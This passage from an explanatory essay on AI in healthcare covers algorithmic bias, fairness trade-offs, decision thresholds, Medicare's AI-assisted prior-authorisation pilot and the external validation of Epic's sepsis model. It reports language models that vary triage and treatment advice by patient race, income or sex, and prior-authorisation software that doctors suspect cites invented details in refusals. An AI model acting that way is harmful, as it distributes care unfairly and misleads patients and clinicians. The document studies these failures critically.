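The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

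*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic centre, so other algorithms may behave differently. The manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the result was specific to that centre. Both analyses show that sicker patients lost places in a programme that most experts consider useful, but neither counted injuries or how many of those patients ended up in an emergency department as a result.

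### Missed disease on chest X-rays

AI models that read medical images can also miss disease more often in some groups. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often the models marked ill patients as having no finding. The models made this mistake more often with women, Black and Hispanic patients, younger patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. This mistake could delay their treatment.

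In 2022, Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker questioned how much of the gap came from the models, arguing that label errors and differences between the groups in the datasets could produce a similar pattern. In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models which picked up more information about patients' demographics tended to have larger gaps between groups. They shrank these gaps by training the models differently, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals.

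### Changing only the patient's identity

Real groups of patients differ in many ways at once, which makes bias hard to isolate. To test a language model for bias, researchers can write two descriptions of the same patient that differ only in race, sex or income, and compare the model's answers. Those answers vary at random, so researchers need many cases or repeated runs. If the answers still differ in a consistent direction, the changed detail is the cause.

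Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and recommended no further testing more often for low-income patients. Some also recommended mental health assessments because of the patient's background. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they did so six to seven times more often than the case warranted for certain LGBTQIA+ patients. A man with chest pain who mentions his husband could get a psychiatric assessment he doesn't need, while a poor patient with the same pain might miss a scan.

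Better models can be just as biased as older ones. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 patient identities and a version with no identity given. Its decisions varied with the patient's identity at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o. Bias also differs between models of the same generation. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

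A difference found by an identity-swap test isn't necessarily a mistake, so someone has to judge whether the patient's identity is medically relevant. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient with pneumonia in hospital and send home one who has a warm bed, because the illness is more dangerous on the street. But it is hard to see how income could be relevant to whether a patient with given symptoms needs a CT scan.

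Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used the same method to test teams of agents. Developers hope that agents discussing a case will correct one another's mistakes. The researchers took 120 real cases from a Boston emergency department and wrote five versions of each. Four described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth did not state a race. Each team consisted of five copies of the same language model. The copies first assessed the patient separately, then revised their answers over two rounds, when they could see some or all of the others' answers. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The main outcome was the triage level, from 1 for patients who need resuscitation to 5 for those who are not urgent.

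Wang and colleagues tested 20 kinds of team, combining five models with four patterns of communication. Each of the 20 treated the Black version of the patient as more urgent on average than the White version, by a small margin of 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. In 360 comparisons for one Qwen3 team, the Black version got the more urgent level 23 times, the White version got it 6 times, and the other 331 were ties. A single agent's triage level was typically 0.7 to 1.0 levels away from the hospital's, so race made much less difference than the models' general inaccuracy. But the effect of race was consistent across 60 runs, of which 57 favoured the Black version, three showed no gap and none favoured the White version.

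Four good agents may outvote a fifth that misreads a blood test, but discussion didn't remove the bias because all the agents shared it. The researchers told the final step to ignore race, then hid race from it. Neither change moved the gap by more than about 0.02 of a triage level, because the levels the agents had assigned already reflected the patient's race. When the researchers prompted every agent to guard against its own bias, the gap grew in 17 of the 20 teams. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier work, had found that changes to prompts showed promise. A hospital that relies on such a prompt should therefore test it on the system it uses.

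Wang and colleagues had more success when they gave each agent a different version of the patient, so that one read about a Black man and another about a White man with the same symptoms. In teams where every agent could see all the others' answers, the difference between those two agents' final answers was 67–94% smaller than the original gap. Leaving race out of the case removed the gap, with almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers point out that deleting the word from real records can leave other clues to race in place. But they did not test their own method on such records, so its advantage over the simpler fix is unproven.

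Wang and colleagues argue that triaging Black patients as more urgent draws limited emergency resources towards one group and can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, although it might look like a welcome correction after the cost algorithm. By their own accuracy figures, however, the models tended to underrate urgency, and in four of the five, the shift brought Black patients slightly closer to the triage levels that the hospital had recorded. The patient harmed may therefore be a White man whose condition the model underrates, and who waits longer than he would have if his record had described him as Black. Either way, the models are distributing care by race, and nobody chose that as a remedy for past discrimination or checked whether it reaches the people who suffered from it.

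### Two measures of fairness that conflict

*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes four of the most popular ways to define equal treatment by a model. Developers can leave out information such as race, but the cost algorithm did that and was still biased. They can require the model to give favourable predictions to the same share of each group, but this makes little sense for a disease that is more common in one group. In medicine, the most useful definitions compare the model's outputs with who is actually ill.

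A model has equal error rates if it misses the same share of ill patients in every group and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. It is calibrated within groups if its scores match the real risk in each group. Both criteria seem reasonable, but an imperfect model generally can't meet both when a disease is more common in one group than another.

The table compares two models on two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people have the disease, and in group B, 50 do. The first model has the same error rates in both groups. The second is calibrated. It gives each person a risk of either 62% or 2% and raises an alarm for those at 62%.

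| | Group A (20% ill) | Group B (5% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model with equal error rates** | | |
| Ill patients who get an alarm | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Healthy people who get an alarm | 80 of 800 (10%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Alarms that are true | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| **Calibrated model** | | |
| Ill patients who get an alarm | 186 of 200 (93%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
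| Healthy people who get an alarm | 114 of 800 (14%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Alarms that are true | 186 of 300 (62%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

When the model's error rates are equal across groups, an alarm is probably correct for a patient in group A but probably false for one in group B, so a doctor who responds to all alarms the same way will overtreat group B. With the calibrated model, an alarm indicates the same probability of illness in both groups, but the model misses 38% of the ill patients in group B and only 7% of those in group A.

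This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. The odds that a patient with an alarm is ill are:

odds after an alarm = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)] × odds before the alarm

When error rates are equal, the part in brackets is the same for both groups, here 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8. The odds of illness before the alarm are 200 to 800 in group A and 50 to 950 in group B. Multiplying both by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1 and about 0.42 to 1, or probabilities of 67% and 30%. Unless the model raises no false alarms, the odds after an alarm can match only if they matched beforehand. A model that raised no false alarms but missed some ill patients would still give a less reliable all-clear in group A.

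The choice of which measure to prioritise depends on what the model is for. A doctor deciding whether a risky operation is worthwhile needs the estimated risk to be right for that patient, which favours calibration. A screening programme is meant to find disease, and people in group B could fairly complain that it finds so much less of theirs. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that no algorithm could satisfy every definition. They chose to test whether patients with equal scores were equally ill, because the programme was meant to help people with complex health needs.

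A well-calibrated model can still misjudge patients' risk if its label is a poor measure of illness. The cost algorithm was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. Group B's low disease rate might also be partly due to missed diagnoses. If doctors had diagnosed only half of the group's cases, the true rate would be 10%, and a model that matched the records perfectly would, on average, estimate the group's members' risk at half the real level.

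### When unequal errors are unjust

Chen and colleagues argue that developers who ignore such problems violate the principle of justice, either by worsening existing inequalities or by creating new ones. Spelled out in full, the argument from unequal errors to injustice might go like this:

1. A model makes more errors, or more serious ones, for one group of patients than for others.
2. People act on its output, so the group gets worse care.
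3. The difference in care has no medical justification.
4. The developer or the hospital could reduce the difference at a reasonable cost, in a way that helps the worse-served group.
5. Health services owe it to patients not to leave them at a disadvantage that is both unjustified and avoidable.

Therefore, a hospital that keeps using the model without trying to improve it wrongs the worse-served group.

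Testing can show that a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others, although the table above shows that the result may depend on which errors are counted. Showing that this inequality affects care takes separate evidence, because staff may catch most of the extra errors. Developers could have done better in some cases than in others. A shortage of X-rays from patients with Paget's disease is understandable because few patients have it, but developers can find records of women, who are half the population.

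What health services owe people is a moral question on which philosophers disagree. Some think inequality between groups is bad in itself. Others care mainly about the worst-off, and object to inequality only when removing it would help them. These views often support the same conclusion, but they lead to different conclusions in the following two examples.

In one hypothetical case, doctors find 70% of skin cancers early in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. A new model raises the figure to 90% for light skin and 80% for dark skin, with no increase in false alarms. This creates a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups, but for every 1,000 cancers in dark-skinned patients, the model finds 100 more early than doctors would. If a hospital rejected the model to keep detection rates equal, those cancers would not be found early.

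Critics can reply that existing care is too low a standard. If the model works less well on dark skin because its developers didn't bother to collect enough photographs, dark-skinned patients miss out on a benefit that they may have helped fund through their taxes. A hospital that buys the model anyway also gives the developer less reason to improve it. These are good reasons to demand a better model and set a deadline for it, but weaker reasons to withhold the current one, because the delay would mean more missed cancers among the patients who are already worse served. The hospital can use the model without wronging these patients, though it may wrong them if it then treats the gap as acceptable.

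This defence works only if the model makes everyone better off. When patients compete for the same beds or appointments, finding more illness in one group can delay care for another. If the hospital had only enough biopsy appointments for the cases doctors used to find, a tool especially good at spotting cancer on light skin could leave dark-skinned patients waiting longer than before.

In the second example, the hospital wants to close the gap but can't improve the model's performance on dark skin, so its engineers adjust the model to find only 80% of cancers on light skin. The error rates are now equal, but the model misses 100 more of every 1,000 cancers in light-skinned patients, and no dark-skinned patient benefits. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit based an objection on it to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, the change is an improvement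 in at least one respect, which many people find hard to believe.

A defender of equality can accept that making a model less accurate so that it serves all patients equally is better in one respect, and still reject the change because a missed cancer matters far more. Dark-skinned patients might trust a hospital more if its tools served everybody equally, and some might then come in for treatment sooner. But the hospital would need evidence of this effect, and it would have to explain to a patient with melanoma why it had deliberately made the model worse at finding the disease. The duty not to inflict harm counts heavily against doing so.

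A developer who trains a model to make its error rates as equal as possible across groups may unintentionally level down, making the model worse for the group it served best. Reporting each group's results before and after the change would reveal this loss, which a single figure for the gap between groups would hide. Sometimes there is a better option, such as lowering the alarm threshold for the worse-served group. This finds more of their cancers but also causes more false alarms and biopsies, so the people harmed belong to the group that benefits.

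Changing the label on the cost algorithm would have moved some places in the programme to sicker patients. Places were limited, so some White patients would have lost theirs, but this would not have been levelling down, which makes some people worse off without benefiting anyone. Those White patients would have lost only the priority they had because the algorithm counted lower spending on Black patients as better health.

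## Goals and thresholds that differ from what patients want

The cost algorithm predicted spending accurately, but spending was the wrong thing to predict. A model can also predict the right thing, from good data, and still lead to bad advice for a particular patient. Its developers or buyers have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is and what a treatment should achieve, and the patient might have decided differently. This mismatch does not show up in the usual measures of accuracy, and more data will not fix it.

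### When every mistake counts the same

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, call one version of this problem "insensitivity to impact". In an earlier comparison they discuss, an AI image reader and dermatologists both had trouble telling melanomas from harmless moles, but the dermatologists erred on the side of caution and called too many moles malignant. They did not do this with less dangerous conditions. Their caution made them look less accurate, but a patient with a suspicious mole would usually want it, and training that rewards only correct answers does not produce it.

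Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 moles, 50 of which are melanomas, and can run the same model at either of two alarm thresholds:

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 20 | 2 |
| Needless biopsies | 10 | 150 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 85% |
| Total cost if a miss is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy | 390 | 188 |
| Total cost if a miss is 4 times as bad | 90 | 158 |

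The high threshold is much more accurate. The low one prevents 18 misses but leads to 140 extra biopsies, so anyone who thinks a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer the low threshold.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let p be the chance that the patient has the disease, C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). "Cost" here means how bad the result is for the patient, including pain and worry as well as money. If the doctor does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If the doctor acts, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Acting is better when

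p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, and therefore

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Tuning a model for accuracy alone weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so the model raises an alarm only when the probability of cancer is above one half. Few doctors would require such a high probability before ordering a biopsy.

Two men might each have a 10% chance of a dangerous prostate cancer, correctly estimated by the same model. The first is 55, has young children and thinks a missed cancer would be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. His threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, so he should have the biopsy. The second is 79 and spent a week in hospital with an infection after his last biopsy. He thinks a missed cancer would be only four times as bad, so his threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, and he should decline. If the hospital had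 built in a 5% threshold and showed only "biopsy recommended", the second man would be advised to have a biopsy even though his risk is below his own threshold.

The rule works only if the model is well calibrated. The harm attributed to a miss should include only what acting would have prevented. Missing a cancer that no treatment can slow harms the patient less than missing a curable one.

Challen and colleagues recommend that developers account for the harms of missed diagnoses and over-diagnosis when training a model. This is better than treating all errors alike, but it applies one weighting of the two harms to every patient. Developers can also change this weighting without meaning to. Models tend to learn best from roughly equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so developers often rebalance the data when a disease is rare. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the model will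 over-diagnose the disease. Where patients' preferences vary a lot, it is usually safer for the model to give a well-calibrated risk and for the doctor and patient to choose the threshold.

### Machine paternalism

Treatment choices involve more than two kinds of mistake. A 74-year-old woman with advanced cancer might expect to live 14 months with a harsh chemotherapy, with much of that time in hospital, or 11 months with a milder drug, mostly at home. A system that ranks treatments by survival will put the chemotherapy first, though she may prefer the milder drug.

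McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that such systems could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for patients without asking what they want. The example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on values, such as how much she would give up for a longer life.
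2. A system that ranks treatments has to rely on some judgement about those values.
3. If that judgement is fixed and hidden, the ranking may reflect priorities that the patient does not share.
4. The ranking influences which treatment she gets.
5. Patients are entitled to have their own values shape their treatment.

Therefore, using such a system risks taking from patients a choice that belongs to them.

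The conclusion depends on the condition in step 3, which McDougall proposes to remove with a "value-flexible" system that would ask about the patient's goals and rank the treatments accordingly. For the woman with cancer, it might ask how many months in hospital she would accept for an extra month of life. This could help a patient who has never had to think about such a question, or whose doctor would not have raised it. But people often struggle to put numbers on these trade-offs, and the designers still choose which goals the system asks about. If it asks only about survival and side effects, its ranking will not account for a patient whose main worry is becoming a burden on her daughter.

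In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes three objections to McDougall's argument. One is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. This does little damage to the argument, because any method of ranking treatments needs a criterion. Another is that machine learning could use large datasets to make medicine more personal. It could predict more precisely how long this woman would live on each drug, but she would still have to decide which life she prefers. A model might also predict her preference from the choices of similar patients, which would be useful if she were unconscious, but if she is awake, the doctor can ask her.

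Di Nucci's remaining objection, that giving advice is different from making the decision, directly challenges step 4. An oncologist can explain that the ranking puts survival first and ask the woman what she cares about. The decision is then still hers, even though the ranking is fixed. But the oncologist needs time for that conversation and has to know what the ranking favours, which is difficult if its values are hidden. Automation bias also makes the top option more likely to become the default. The objection shows that a fixed ranking need not be paternalistic, but not how often it is in practice.

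Doctors have hidden values too, and some have always steered patients towards the treatment they would choose themselves. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can sometimes find another doctor, but a widely used AI system could apply the same priorities in hundreds of hospitals, though its owner could also correct them everywhere at once.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses how physicians should work with AI systems when the two disagree. Some of these disagreements may be about thresholds rather than medical facts. A doctor and a model can both estimate a man's risk of cancer at 10% and still make different recommendations because they apply different thresholds. Finding out whether he has cancer would not settle that disagreement, but asking him which risks he would accept might.

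### A payer's goals: Medicare's pilot in six states

When other people pay for a treatment, their values count as well as the patient's. Insurers have an interest in refusing care that does not work, and many require prior authorisation, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will cover a treatment. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note a rise in reported AI-assisted blanket denials, particularly by private Medicare Advantage plans. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 or disabled, had rarely required prior authorisation.

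In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services that the agency considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Private companies, which may use AI, review doctors' requests for approval before treatment. Doctors can still provide a treatment without asking first, but a reviewer will then examine the claim before Medicare pays.

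In Oklahoma, doctors upload a patient's records, and software from Humata Health compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. In BBC Science Focus's *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, says the AI can approve a request but cannot refuse one. If it does not find everything it needs, a nurse or doctor takes over. BBC Science Focus gives the tool's accuracy as 88%. In a KFF Health News investigation republished by Local News Matters, Friese described the 88% as the share of requests with adequate clinical support that get an immediate yes. By that description, the other 12% of patients with adequate support have to wait for a person to review their request, and the figure does not measure how many of them that person wrongly turns down.

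In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal, and promises audits and penalties for inaccurate decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and patients can appeal once Medicare denies a claim. These rules prohibit refusals by software alone, but they do not guarantee that a reviewer will look far beyond what the software has flagged, and outsiders can't easily check whether one does. Jeff Marr, a health economist at Brown University, told BBC Science Focus that the system is "a complete black box".

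The companies receive a share of the savings from their reviews, which has caused much of the suspicion. In the threshold formula, a false alarm is refusing treatment that the patient needs, and a miss is paying for treatment that does no good. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wasted payment should refuse only when the chance of waste is above 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. A company paid from savings has a financial reason to refuse at a lower chance than that, because the patient bears the harm of a wrongful refusal. CMS tries to correct the incentive by withholding payment for refusals that are reversed on appeal and by making the companies bear the cost of resubmissions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found that poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%. This is evidence that the penalty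 is weak, but it does not prove that any company set its software, or told its reviewers, to refuse more.

Patients and doctors describe long waits and baffling refusals. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, told BBC Science Focus that Medicare had refused his steroid injection three times and that he had offered to pay for it himself, which might have cost $600. He was outraged to learn that AI had made the decision. CMS's rules require a clinician to review each refusal, but both accounts could be true if the clinician merely approved the software's decision. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who had been getting injections for years. In 2026 he spent ten hours on the road for one injection because his clinic told him on arrival that he now needed approval.

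Some doctors suspect that the software invents details. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness as the reason, Local News Matters reports. An Arizona doctor who asked for a neck injection received a refusal about the middle of the back. A hurried human reviewer could also have made these apparent mistakes, and Friese said he had not heard of the AI inventing details.

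The evidence of delay is much stronger, because some of it comes from CMS's own files. CMS tells doctors to expect a decision within 72 hours, but the records released to EFF include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS warned four of the six companies about their performance. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS told the Washington contractor, Virtix, that its pattern of denials raised questions. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

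EFF also reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Wasteful requests, missing paperwork and bad decisions could each lead to many refusals, and the number of refusals doesn't show which was responsible. Virtix has said it may deny requests when documents are missing. A worker at a Washington surgery told BBC Science Focus that all of the surgery's appeals had succeeded, which suggests bad decisions, but this is evidence from only one surgery.

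The first study of the pilot's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had considered for the pilot but left out showed no significant change, so the approval requirement probably caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. One of the researchers, Michael Barnett, suggested in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that doctors may be adapting to the new system. The researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients did not receive were wasteful or necessary. They also could not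 isolate the effect of AI, because the comparison states had no approval requirement at all, and such a requirement might have reduced treatment even if people had done all the reviewing.

CMS has a reasonable case for some kind of check. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. CMS does not wrong patients by refusing to pay for treatment that would not help them. But Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, told KFF Health News that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse. Many of the patients who have to wait may therefore be entitled to their treatment.

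Suppose 10 of every 100 requests for a procedure are wasteful, and reviewers stop all 10 but delay the other 90 by three weeks. For each wasteful procedure prevented, nine patients then spend three more weeks in pain. A payer might accept that tradeoff when the patients would not. It would be much easier to defend if software approved most of the 90 requests immediately and the remaining patients did not wait for weeks.

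## Models used on patients unlike those they were trained on

Two hospitals that agree on how bad each kind of mistake is can still need different alarm thresholds, because their patients differ. The hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, for example, missed many more fractures at Stanford until the researchers lowered its threshold. Such failures often result from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can happen suddenly, when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere, or over several years in the hospital that developed it. Staff may not notice, since a model's confidence scores can be just as high for patients unlike those in its training data.

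### What can change

Let X be the information a model receives about a patient, such as age and blood results, and let Y be whether the patient has the disease. P(X, Y) is how often each combination occurs among a hospital's patients. There are two ways to split it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance that a patient with particular inputs has the disease. P(X | Y) is how often those inputs occur among patients with the disease, or among patients without it.

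Sometimes only the inputs change, so P(X) is different but P(Y | X), the chance that a patient with given inputs is ill, stays the same. If a hospital where half the patients are women used the kidney-injury model whose training data were 6% female, half the patients it was used on would come from a group that was rare in training. A model that had learned P(Y | X) perfectly would still be accurate, but real models make their worst errors where they had few training examples. Challen and colleagues expected a similar problem with a skin-cancer model. It was trained on photographs of lesions that doctors had already chosen to biopsy, so it might do worse at screening the general public, whose lesions look different and who have a different risk of cancer.

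The disease rate, P(Y), can also change while ill and healthy patients look the same as before. Challen and colleagues cite a study of models that predicted acute kidney injury. As the condition became rarer over the years, the models produced more and more false alarms. Engineers call such gradual change "drift".

In other cases, the relation between inputs and disease, P(Y | X), changes. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a model that predicts which patients with a severe infection will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond to its warnings with fluids and steroids, many of those patients will avoid the problem. Readings that used to be followed by dangerously low blood pressure will then often be followed by recovery.

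New equipment can change the data even when the patients stay the same, because scanners from different manufacturers record the same eye differently. Challen and colleagues describe a retinal-scan model that worked on images from one machine but failed on those from another until its developers added a step that made the two sets of images comparable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* reports a similar problem with an MRI model for kidney tumours, which did worse on scanners not made by GE. Among the radiology models covered by *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, specificity fell by up to 24% at outside hospitals, though sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests.

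### The same model with fewer ill patients

A change in the disease rate is the easiest shift to work through with numbers. If a hospital takes the earlier example model, with its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, and uses it where only 20 in 1,000 patients are ill instead of 100, the results are:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
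| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of alarms are now correct, down from 47%. Overall accuracy has risen from 89% to 89.8%, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy would think the model had improved.

A hospital can correct for this shift if it knows both disease rates:

new odds of illness = old odds × (odds of disease here ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

In the training data, the odds of disease for a patient with an alarm were 80 to 90, or 0.89. The overall odds of disease are 20 to 980 here and were 100 to 900 in the training data, a ratio of 0.18. Multiplying 0.89 by 0.18 gives odds of 0.16, or a probability of 14%. Without this correction, a doctor would read "47%" for a patient whose real risk is less than a third of that. The correction is valid only if ill and healthy patients still look the same as before, so it would not help with a new scanner.

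If the disease is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs, staff who acted on every alarm would treat 98 people needlessly and 16 who were ill. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists unnecessary tests, antibiotics and transfers to intensive care among the possible results of false alarms. Staff may also stop paying attention to the alarms. If nurses ignored half of them, the model would help only 8 of the 20 ill patients, although its measured sensitivity would still be 80%.

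When a model is moved to a place where the disease is more common, the danger is instead that more of the patients who set off no alarm are ill. If 300 in 1,000 patients had the disease, 690 would set off no alarm, and 60 of those would be ill. That is 9%, compared with 2% in the original example, so doctors who assumed that no alarm meant no disease would send more ill people home.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. Sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6%, and 14.5% of alarms were true. These figures are very close to those in the table.

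A hospital can't calculate how well a model will work from its own disease rate and test results from elsewhere, because sensitivity and specificity can change along with the disease rate. In the sepsis model's results by age, patients over 69 had ten times the sepsis rate of those under 34, yet only 13.7% of the older patients' alarms were true, compared with 22.9% for the younger ones. The higher rate would have made alarms more reliable if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, but the model raised false alarms for 32% of the older patients without sepsis and for less than 1% of the younger ones.

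### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, compared the scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

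Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alarm score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays, but only 12% of alarms were correct, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alarm could have helped most.

Distribution shift was probably not the only reason for the gap between these figures and Epic's. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when doctors began to act. The researchers used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after doctors had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question.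 A later study, described in Becker's Hospital Review, found that the model picked out high-risk patients 87% of the time over a whole stay, but only 62% of the time before they met the criteria for sepsis and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Its senior researcher, Jenna Wiens, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. If so, alarms based on those inputs would tell doctors what they already suspected.

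Results also differed widely between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals cited by Patel and colleagues, the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, while the two best results came from hospitals with sepsis rates of 4% and 4.8%. The study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, so chance can't explain the spread. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

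Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the alarm at whatever score caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
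|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one everywhere. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, for whom the model cannot give reliable scores. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the rest would have caught only about 42% of the total.

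A model's measured performance also depends heavily on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle and colleagues got an area under the curve of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. The second method gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing them for eight hours, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, possibly because early false alerts blocked later ones that would have been useful. Their hospitals had not tuned the model, so silencing might do less damage elsewhere, but a hospital should test its effect before relying on it.

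Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally tuned second version of the model at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. Across three standard definitions, between 1.2% and 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They found no drift, but they looked for it over only five and a half months.

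When Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of the sepsis model in March 2026, they got 0.65, well below Epic's reported range. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the reviewed studies covered its first-generation models. This is a fair point for sepsis, since all three pooled studies tested the first version. But in August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used that version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

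### Fairness at the next hospital

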